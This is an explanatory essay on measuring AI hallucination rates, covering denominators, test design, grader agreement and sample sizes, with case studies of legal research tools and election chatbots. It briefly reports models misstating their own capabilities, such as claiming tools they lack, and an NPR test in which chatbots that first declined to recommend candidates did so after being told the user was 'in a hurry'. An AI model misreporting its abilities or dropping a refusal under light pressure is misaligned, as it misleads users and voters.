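In 2025 OpenAI defined hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", a definition that judges statements against facts about the world. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model in September, applies a similar idea to whole responses. OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error, and had the new model respond. It measured how often a response contained any error, which it calls the response-level hallucination rate, and how often the model repeated the error the user had reported.

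OpenAI found that Astra made "substantially fewer" factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that the test conversations are unusually difficult and that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The test consists of cases that earlier models got wrong, so a new model might do better on some of them by luck, even if it were no more accurate overall. The test shows whether old mistakes persist, but it may exaggerate progress.

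The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives different figures of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark", without saying what counted as a hallucination or what the denominator was. They appear among the alignment results, which mostly concern whether a model stays within its instructions. Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Sol was three times as likely as Astra to misstate its own capabilities. Since 12.2 is about three times 4.2, the two may be the same test. If so, the advertised rate covers false statements about what the model can do, such as claiming to have a tool it lacks, and has little to do with errors about law or medicine.

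The number was also unstable. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's rate was 4.2% when the page first appeared, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again by the following evening. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model and the test set-up. That much noise is reasonable for a score of 60%, but it could be almost as large as a score of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of test items.

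Artificial Analysis tested the same model that month. In *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), it reports a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra at its maximum effort setting, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's accuracy was also four points higher. Both tests showed a clear improvement, but Artificial Analysis' 51% is about twelve times OpenAI's figure of 4.2%.

The denominator explains part of this difference. At two slightly lower effort settings, Astra had net scores of 43 and 44. If its net score at maximum effort was also about 43, it answered roughly 62% of the questions correctly and 19% wrongly, so dividing the wrong answers by all questions would reduce the 51% rate to about 19%. The rest presumably comes from the questions, which Artificial Analysis chose to be hard for leading models, and from whatever OpenAI counted as a hallucination. The two figures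 don't conflict, but a buyer can't use either to check the other.

Anthropic divides the subject differently, testing separately for factual hallucinations and for input hallucinations, which concern the material a user supplies, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It treats both as matters of honesty, which in its view includes truthfulness, or asserting only what the model believes to be true, and calibration, which includes not guessing when confidence is low. As with the HalluLens definition, a model can meet this standard and still be wrong.

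Google's headline FACTS scores are the share of responses that pass, and a response does not pass if the model declines to answer. A low score may therefore mean that the model makes many mistakes or that it often declines to answer.

### Matching the denominator to the user

A common complaint about the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is that readers mistake it for the chance of getting a false answer. A technology forum commenter, aesthesia, explains that the rate applies only when the model doesn't know the answer. The chance of getting a hallucination in everyday use also depends on how often the model doesn't know the answer and how closely the user's questions resemble those in the test.

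The complaint is fair, because two models can answer the same share of questions wrongly and have very different hallucination rates. In 2025 Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%, meaning that it answered 26% of the remaining questions wrongly, or about 22% of the whole test. A year later, on the revised questions, Fable 5.1 also answered about 22% wrongly, but its hallucination rate was about 69%. Artificial Analysis has also used "hallucinate" in two ways. Its launch note, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), said that all but three models were "more likely to hallucinate than give a correct answer", which compares wrong answers with right ones across the whole test, while the hallucination rate excludes the questions a model answered correctly.

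The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 40%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions on which it had abstained, it still gets 20 wrong but abstains on only 10, so its rate rises to 67%. The increase from GPT-6 Astra's 51% in September to GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% in November could reflect more guessing, more knowledge or the change of questions in between.

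Even so, the rate has one advantage: easy questions don't affect it. If a vendor added a thousand questions like "What is the capital of France?" to a test, its error rate across all questions would fall sharply, but its hallucination rate would stay the same because that rate leaves out correct answers. The hallucination rate is therefore a good measure of how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, as long as nobody presents it as the rate of errors in use.

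That behaviour matters most to engineers who can respond when a model abstains, such as by running a search or passing the question to a person. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, with modest knowledge but a low hallucination rate, may suit such systems. A law firm estimating how many mistakes a tool will make in a year needs the share of all questions that the tool answers wrongly. A lawyer who already has an answer needs the share of given answers that are wrong, which was about 24% for Fable 5.1 and 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. If the answer is a long memo for a client, the per-answer rate is more useful than the per-claim rate, since one false claim can spoil the whole memo.

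Accuracy alone may be enough where wrong answers do little harm. Artificial Analysis gives the example of writing new features for a program, where an attempt that might not work can still be useful. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works.

Another method is to weight mistakes by the harm they do. Suppose a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, and an abstention does neither. The value of a model is then the percentage right minus *k* times the percentage wrong. On the October 2026 figures, Fable 5.1 is the better choice when *k* is below about 0.5, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better when *k* is above that. For a lawyer who acts on answers without checking them, *k* might easily be 5. Carbon would then score about +36 and Fable 5.1 would score −42, which is worse than the 0 scored by a tool that never answered.

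## Choosing the questions, the graders and the sample size

An error rate also depends on which questions the tester asks. Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrongly, but Artificial Analysis picked those questions because they are hard for leading models. The figure alone can't show how often Fable 5.1 is wrong in ordinary use.

### Typical questions and difficult ones

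OpenAI deliberately chose difficult questions for SimpleQA, the set it later used to compare gpt-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the question writers saw how four OpenAI models answered each question and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, got 38% of the finished set right. It would almost certainly have scored higher if the writers had also kept the questions that none of the four models got wrong.

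A set like this is good for comparing models, which might all score close to 100% on easy questions. It can't measure how often models make errors in everyday use, and it may be unfair to the models used to select the questions. Wei and colleagues checked for unfairness by testing Anthropic's models, which weren't used in the selection. The best of them got only 29% right, so the questions were hard for another company's models too.

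A sample of real use can provide an everyday error rate, at least for the period it comes from. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations from one week in September. About 0.51% of US conversations in Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, were about elections or voting. A random sample of 1,000 US conversations would therefore contain about five on the subject, far too few to measure how well Claude answers voters. By Election Day, the share had risen to more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). An overall error rate from September would have given voting questions about a tenth of the weight they had on Election Day, when mistakes about polling hours mattered most.

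Cheng and colleagues combined the two methods for the FACTS Parametric test. They started with questions that reflected the interests of many users, then kept only those that were difficult for models. The test therefore covers realistic topics, but its questions are harder than those users typically ask.

Two sides can dispute the choice of questions even when both have their facts right. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of that story, NPR tried five chatbots on races in New York, and all five declined at first. After NPR told the chatbots that the user was "in a hurry", four of the five listed candidates. OpenAI objected that the test did not represent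 how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US Claude conversations.

Both replies are about how often this happens, but NPR tested whether it could happen at all. One counterexample disproves a claim that a product never recommends candidates, however unusual the prompt. To estimate how many voters received such a list, NPR would have needed to know how often people ask and how often they persist after a refusal.

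Magesh and colleagues wrote their legal questions to resemble real research. Their set contained 80 general research questions, 70 that depended on a particular place or time, 30 that asked for simple facts and 22 that rested on a false premise. They registered the list publicly before testing, so they couldn't later drop questions the tools had answered well. More false-premise questions would still have raised the scores, because the tools were most accurate on those and less accurate on the questions closest to lawyers' daily work.

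Suppose a tool errs on 4% of general questions and 30% of questions about recent changes in the law. Its overall error rate is 6.6% if one question in ten is about a recent change, and 17% if half are. A law firm that sees only the overall rate can't work out the rate for its own mix of questions.

### Questions that go out of date or leak

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, notes that US election procedures differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. A grader using a reference answer from 2024 might therefore mark a correct reply in 2026 as wrong and accept an outdated one.

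Test designers often avoid this problem by asking only about facts that don't change. SimpleQA's writers couldn't ask who Meredith's partner is in *Grey's Anatomy*, but they could ask who it was in season 13. The rule also excludes questions such as "When is the registration deadline?", which a system can get wrong by giving an old date. A high SimpleQA score is therefore weak evidence about how a product handles such questions.

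Public tests can also leak into training data. OpenAI published SimpleQA with its answers so that anyone could use it, and a company that later trains a model on web text may collect those answers, which would raise the model's score without improving its performance on other questions. Developers can produce a similar effect without a leak if they repeatedly adjust a model to do well on one test. Cheng and colleagues keep some of the FACTS questions private to guard against this, though outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. If a vendor quotes a high score on a public test that is older than its model, a score on new questions of the same type would help show whether the improvement is real.

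### Faults in the reference answers

Before releasing SimpleQA, OpenAI had a new person answer 1,000 of its questions, and the grading software marked 56 of the answers as wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56. They blamed 15 on the software and 13 on the person, which left 28 faulty questions, or about 3% of the sample. Some were ambiguous, such as those that asked for the distance between cities without saying whether by road or by air. Others had more than one right answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

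A 3% fault rate in a test hardly matters when models get 60% of the questions wrong. But for a product that is wrong 2% of the time, most of the apparent errors would be faults in the test.

Google researchers found more problems with the set and cut it from 4,326 questions to 1,000 in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). The original included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and about a third of all its answers were dates, so a model that was bad at dates would do badly overall. The researchers removed near-duplicates, allowed only one question per source page, and balanced the topics and answer types. They also dropped questions whose sources were on websites that restrict AI companies' use of their content.

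That left 1,218 questions. They removed another 145, or 12%, because the questions were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. This is four times OpenAI's estimate of 3%, probably partly because, when choosing between similar questions, they had favoured those that three leading models all got wrong. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong, so selecting for difficulty also selects for faulty questions.

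Haas and colleagues also replaced many exact figures with ranges. One question asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the original answer was 8,282, so a reply of 8,333 counted as wrong. The new version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Introducing ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions. (The score is the harmonic mean, a kind of average, of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.)

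Correcting the test had made it easier, so Haas and colleagues removed 73 questions that all the leading models could answer. Gemini's score fell to 55.6, close to the 55.1 it had on the original SimpleQA. Other models' scores changed more. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lost 4, while o4-mini gained almost 3. GPT-4o was one of the three models they had used to identify hard questions, which probably put it at a disadvantage.

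Google has since cited SimpleQA's errors to dispute Oumi's study of Google's search summaries. A vendor can also benefit from confusion between the two editions, since a claim that names only "SimpleQA" may refer to either.

### Testing the product that people use

In autumn 2026 the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions about the midterms. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the researchers took the prompts word for word from top Google autocomplete searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared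 with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers did part of their research through its developer interface, or API. An API lets another program send questions directly to a model. A consumer app adds the company's instructions and may add features such as web search, so the same model can answer differently in the app than through the API. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

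That comparison is evidence that the interface didn't cause most of the errors, but its strength depends on how many voting questions it included. If Claude were wrong 33% of the time through the API and 20% of the time on the web, the testers would need about 180 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The web version was also changing. Anthropic said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve how it responds to requests for voting advice.

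The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024), an opinion piece about an earlier test, describes a similar dispute. Experts had rated half of the AI models' answers to voters' questions as inaccurate, including a claim by Meta's Llama 2 that Californians could vote by text message. Meta objected that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would not use it for such questions. However, public chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe used it.

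Instructions can affect the results too. To compare GPT-4 with the legal products, Magesh and colleagues tested it through its API and told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". GPT-4 might have declined more questions without that instruction. When a claim names only a brand, such as "Claude" or "Copilot", readers can't tell which model, settings and instructions produced the figure, or whether customers get the same ones.

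Other tests of election answers in 2026 gave very different results. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the firm Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots, and a problem with accuracy, bias or source selection in 90%. Definitions explain the gap between 36% and 90%, but they explain less of the gap between 13.9% and 36%, since both of those figures are for factual errors. Differences in products, questions and graders probably account for much of that gap.

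### How far graders agree

In the legal study, one of three graders scored each answer as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. A fourth grader then scored a random sample of 48 answers using only the written rules, without seeing the first grades. The two grades matched for 41 of the 48 answers (85.4%).

Graders sometimes agree by luck. If two people each pass 95% of answers and fail 5%, choosing at random without reading them, they will agree about 90% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, then

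κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Magesh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77. With observed agreement of 85.4%, this implies that about 37% agreement would have occurred by chance, since (0.854 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.77.

That is good agreement for open-ended legal answers, but 48 answers is a small sample, so the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9. Kappa also measures only consistency, so graders who follow the same mistaken rule will agree perfectly. If a vendor reports "95% agreement between reviewers" without a kappa, the figure may reflect little more than reviewers passing almost every answer.

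Grading by hand is slow, so many large tests use a judge model. How well a judge matches human graders depends heavily on the task. On SimpleQA, the judge only has to compare a short answer with a reference. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades. To find harder cases, Haas and colleagues had a judge grade each response ten times and looked for the ones it graded least consistently. One was an answer to a question about how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer was 200, and the model's answer was three a minute, or 180 an hour.

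Judging whether a document supports a long response is harder. The two FACTS judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with human raters on 72% and 76% of responses, or kappas of only about 0.3. Magesh and colleagues rejected judge models because grading legal answers requires close attention to whether the answers follow the authorities they cite.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A tester can correct an error rate for a judge's mistakes if people have checked enough of its grades. They need to know its sensitivity, the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its specificity, the share of right answers that it passes. The judge flags some wrong answers correctly and some right answers by mistake, so

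observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 100 of 1,000 answers, an observed rate of 10%. The true error rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 6.7%. About 67 answers are wrong, and the judge flagged 53 of them. The other 47 flagged answers are right.

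The FACTS comparison shows how misleading an uncorrected total can be. GPT-5 flagged about 36% of the responses as ungrounded, while the human raters flagged 21%. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closer, at about 23%, because the ungrounded responses it missed were nearly offset by the grounded ones it wrongly flagged. Its total would have been accurate enough for a headline figure, but a business that used Flash to block ungrounded replies would have let half of them through.

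A small change in specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. In the example of 1,000 answers, a specificity of 93% would give a true rate of 4.1%, and 97% would give 9.1%. People would have to check about 450 correct answers to measure a specificity of about 95% to within two points. Published checks can be much smaller. Oumi adjusted its estimates for its judges' mistakes, but one of the hand checks it describes used only 25 accurate search summaries.

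If errors are rare, the correction can fail. A judge with 95% specificity flags about 5% of answers even when all of them are right. If it flags 4%, the formula gives a negative error rate. If a vendor advertises a 1% error rate measured by such a judge, either that rate or the judge's stated specificity is probably wrong.

### How many answers are enough

Even with a perfect grader, the result of a small test depends partly on luck. If a test of *n* answers gives an error rate *p*, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

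*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If testers repeated the test many times with new questions of the same type, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The same formula works for accuracy, and gives an interval of 35% to 49% for the 42% that Magesh and colleagues measured for Westlaw's tool on about 200 questions. Thomson Reuters' figure of about 90% is far outside that interval, so luck can't explain the disagreement. Intervals are much wider for smaller groups of questions, and the margin for the 22 false-premise questions could be as much as 21 points in either direction.

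The number of test items would also show how precise OpenAI's 4.2% hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra is. With 100 items, a rate of about 4% would have an interval of roughly 2% to 10%. With 1,000 items it would be roughly 3% to 6%. (These ranges come from a more exact formula, because the simple one works poorly for low rates.)

The formulas also assume that the answers are independent. SimpleQA's 119 questions about Colombian municipalities count as 119 separate tests, although a model that was not trained on the relevant records will probably fail most of them. The voting researchers had collected 151,872 answers by late October, but these covered only 63 races, or more than 2,400 answers per race. Many of these answers could share a single cause of error, in which case the true uncertainty is larger than the formulas give.

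If a test finds no errors, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the product were perfect. The "rule of three" instead gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the true error rate, where *n* is the number of answers tested. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* answers in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the limit. A test with no errors in 100 answers is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

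The medical software company Pieces advertised a rate of severe hallucinations below 1 in 100,000. By this rule, a company would need to review about 300,000 cases and find no severe errors to show such a rate with 95% confidence. At five minutes per case, that is 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one reviewer. If the reviewers found one severe error, the company would need about 474,000 cases. If they noticed only 80% of severe errors, it would need 375,000 cases even if they found none. When a vendor advertises such a rate without stating how many cases people reviewed, buyers lack the number they most need to judge it.

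## Legal research products: "hallucination-free" citations and wrong answers

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York ruled on sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent case in which a lawyer filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Within six months LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate US legal research, had both released AI research tools and were advertising them as protection against such mistakes.

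Magesh and colleagues collected vendors' claims about hallucination in legal research tools. LexisNexis promised that Lexis+ AI would deliver "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, said that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations in Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research by relying on "the trusted content within Westlaw".

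Executives at Thomson Reuters used "hallucination" in two ways. In February 2024 Westlaw's Mike Dahn said on a podcast that giving the model real cases and statutes "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". The legal technology site LawSites later printed the rest of his answer, in which he added that his team didn't often see a made-up case name or statute, so he seems to have meant invented sources. Two months before the podcast, a colleague had defined hallucinations in a press release as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false". If a tool cites a real but outdated page and gives the wrong deadline for an appeal, it has hallucinated by the colleague's definition but not by Dahn's apparent meaning.

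### The Stanford tests

Magesh and colleagues tested the products in the spring of 2024 and published the final version of their paper in 2025. Their 202 questions fell into the four groups described earlier. One bar exam problem concerned a man who tried to burn down his own warehouse, mistakenly believing that this was arson. In one false-premise question, they asked for a case showing that a pedestrian could be guilty of stealing sunlight from a solar panel.

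Between 22 March and 22 April, the researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, and GPT-4, which answered without retrieving documents. They tested Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also a Thomson Reuters product, in late May.

The graders first decided whether each answer was correct. Any false statement made an answer incorrect, even if it had no bearing on the question, while an answer that was true but only partly addressed the question passed. For correct answers, they then checked whether the citations shown to the user supported the key points and were applicable law. The paper illustrates the scheme with the question of whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage:

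- "Yes", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that established the right, is accurate.
- "Yes", citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded.
- "Yes", with no citation, is ungrounded.
- "No" is incorrect, whatever it cites.

Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. They classified ungrounded answers and refusals as incomplete. The percentages below come from their counts for each type of question, and an asterisk marks a rate they did not state in this form.

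| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% | 49% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 63% | 8% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% | 43% |
| Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers* | 21% | 44% | 46% | 47% |
| Average length in words | 219 | 350 | 175 | not given |

(The paper gives Westlaw's accuracy as 42% in one place and 41% in another. The counts show 85 accurate answers out of 202, which is 42%.)

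Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate for different reasons. Lexis+ AI answered most questions, while Ask Practical Law AI left nearly two-thirds without a full answer and was wrong on almost half of the rest. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than the Westlaw tool but also answered accurately more often (49% to 42%), though that difference could be due to chance. Westlaw's longer answers had more room for mistakes, but at Lexis+ AI's rate of error per word, about 31% of answers that long would have contained a mistake, compared with Westlaw's actual 44%.

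Most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe involve real sources. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*. In another answer, it stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorized camping on state land and cited the decision that had struck it down.

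The two companies' tools tended to fail at different stages. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often after the tool had found relevant documents, so drawing on "trusted content within Westlaw" could not rule them out.

Many of the Westlaw tool's false statements seemed to come from overruled cases that it didn't cite. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw marks as no longer good law. If they are right, this safeguard against bad citations also removed the user's best clue that a statement was false.

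### The same answers under other definitions

Lexis+ AI's answer about the fictional Judge Wilgarten met LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" citations because its link led to a real decision, although another judge had written it. Two of the 202 questions were about Wilgarten, and Lexis+ AI hallucinated on both. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question and still be "hallucination-free" under such a narrow definition.

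The graders had a separate label for invented sources, but the paper doesn't report how many they found. The published data therefore give only an upper limit on the hallucination rate under the narrower definitions.

| What counts as an error | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a document that doesn't exist (LexisNexis's promise) | 17% at most, probably near 0% | 33% at most |
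| An invented case or statute (Dahn's apparent meaning) | 17% at most | 33% at most |
| A completely false response (Thomson Reuters press release) | 17% at most | 33% at most |
| A false statement or a misgrounded citation (the Stanford study) | 17% | 33% |
| Anything short of a correct answer with valid sources | 35% | 58% |

The first figure for Lexis+ AI is probably near zero, since Magesh and colleagues accept that the tool linked to real documents, though they mention one user's report that it cited cases from 2025 before that year had begun. Dahn's "nearly zero" may also have been true in the sense he seems to have intended. The closest thing to a counterexample in the paper is a Westlaw answer that referred to a nonexistent paragraph in Rule 4007, a real federal bankruptcy rule.

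LexisNexis could therefore have kept its promise in full while more than a third of the tool's answers fell short of what a lawyer needed. Even a working link doesn't prove that the cited case is real. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes what happened when the judge in *Mata* attached one of ChatGPT's invented decisions to his order. Westlaw and Lexis both at first loaded the decision's text with live links, some of which led to other fake cases. Both have since occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation number. These errors were in the databases, not in the AI tools.

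### What the publishers replied

LexisNexis responded that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Jeffrey Pfeifer, its chief product officer, told LawSites that "linked" meant the user could open the source. He said a missing link indicated that the company could not validate the citation, and that the company told users this in the product. He also said LexisNexis's own analysis had found a much lower hallucination rate, and that a version released in late April had addressed many of the problems.

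This fairly describes what the words literally promised. But by 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary defined an AI's hallucinations as false information, and a buyer who knew that sense could easily have taken "hallucination-free" as a promise about the answers. One sentence in LexisNexis's reply describes its citations as "100% authority-backed". Magesh and colleagues quote a sentence from another LexisNexis post that is identical except for the phrase "100% hallucination-free". The new phrase, "authority-backed", avoids the disputed word, but a buyer could misread it in the same way.

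LexisNexis disputed the study's definition but used its rankings to promote its product. The company began its reply by saying that Lexis+ AI had significantly outperformed Ask Practical Law AI, and ended by offering a free trial.

Thomson Reuters had a stronger complaint about the first version of the study, from May 2024. That version covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on how-to guides and articles by the company's own lawyers, not the full body of cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters said this was not a tool for researching primary law and that the study should have tested Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, tried one of the paper's examples on the Westlaw tool. He asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, and the tool correctly replied that she hadn't.

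The complaint was justified, but Thomson Reuters had refused the Stanford team's three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. It gave them access after the first version of the study came out. LawSites reported in June that the Westlaw product "did not fare well". It was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

### Can the choice of questions explain 90% against 42%?

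Dahn then replied to the revised paper on behalf of Thomson Reuters, writing that the company's own tests showed accuracy of about 90% "based on how our customers use it". The tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled any disagreement. This was more thorough than the Stanford team's procedure, in which a second person independently graded only a sample of the answers. Dahn suggested that the study found more errors partly because it included types of question that his team rarely or never saw.

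The counts by question type make it possible to test this explanation.

| Question group | Questions | Lexis+ AI accurate | Westlaw accurate | Westlaw hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | 66% | 45% | 34% |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | 67% | 44% | 41% |
| False premise | 22 | 73% | 73% | 23% |
| Factual recall | 30 | 50% | 7% | 17% |

The Westlaw tool did best on false-premise questions, at 73%, so no mix of these four groups could average 90%. The paper also divides the questions into fifteen narrower types, and the tool scored above 70% on only one of them, a pair of questions about Judge Wilgarten, who doesn't exist. For the tool to reach 90% on a mix of these types, about two-thirds of customers' questions would have to be about nonexistent judges.

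Dahn was right that some of the questions were not typical. Thirty asked for facts such as the year or author of a decision, and another 20 asked how one Supreme Court case had treated another. Lawyers can look such things up in Westlaw without AI. The tool gave incomplete responses to 36 of these 50 questions. Leaving out all 50 raises its accuracy from 42% to 53%, but it also raises its hallucination rate from 33% to 37%, because the tool hallucinated less often on these questions than on the rest.

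A looser definition of accuracy makes a bigger difference. If every response without a hallucination counted as accurate, including refusals, the Westlaw tool would score 67%. Some of the remaining 23-point gap may come from stricter grading, since the Stanford graders failed an answer for any false statement, however trivial. Dahn did not explain in his reply what his lawyers counted as accurate.

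The rest could come from differences within the groups. Customers may mostly ask about settled points of law, which could be easier than bar exam problems or disputes that reached the Supreme Court. Thomson Reuters could show this by publishing a sample of its questions, answers and grades, but so far outsiders have only the percentage.

Magesh and colleagues wrote difficult questions, partly because those most need research and partly to test whether RAG had solved hallucination, as the marketing implied. The errors they found showed that it had not. They did not present their figures as error rates for everyday use, and a score of 42% on hard questions does not disprove a score of 90% on ordinary ones. But it does suggest that lawyers shouldn't apply the 90% figure to hard questions. On the eleven questions about recent changes in the law, the Westlaw tool gave four accurate answers and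 six hallucinated ones.

### Later tests and missing products

Both companies have since developed further or replaced the products these figures describe. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the figures with caution, because LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel that August. People still quote the old figures as if they were current. In June 2026, for example, UNC Law Library wrote that legal research systems "do" hallucinate, "at rates of 17%-33%".

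One reason is that the market leaders have been missing from later tests. The evaluation company Vals AI published its first report on legal AI in February 2025, covering seven kinds of legal work. It had also planned to cover research, but moved that to a separate study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), published in October. Some vendors that had agreed to have their research tools tested for the first report chose not to take part in the second. The second study tested OpenAI's ChatGPT and products from three smaller legal companies, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, but none from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters.

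Vals tests a product only with the vendor's consent and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. This helps Vals get access that the Stanford team had to request repeatedly, but the published scores may overstate how well the market as a whole performs, because vendors that expect to do badly can withdraw.

For the October study, law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith helped write 200 questions with model answers. The AI products answered them in July 2025, and so did a group of lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Half of the score was for accuracy, 40% for the quality of the sources and 10% for whether the answer was clear enough to send to a colleague or client.

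The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products scored 78% to 81% on questions they were able to answer, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on sources. Scores were an average of 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT did equally well on these and on single-jurisdiction questions. The prompts told the products which jurisdiction's law to search, so the test may have understated how often they would search the wrong one.

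The overall score is hard to compare with a hallucination rate. A correct answer with no sources could earn up to 60 points out of 100, while a wrong answer with excellent sources and clear prose could earn 50. The Stanford graders would have called the first incomplete and the second a hallucination. The accuracy score can also mislead, because the graders could give partial credit. A score of 80% might mean that a fifth of the answers were worthless or that nearly all were slightly incomplete. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* nevertheless concludes from the accuracy score that about one response in five contained errors.

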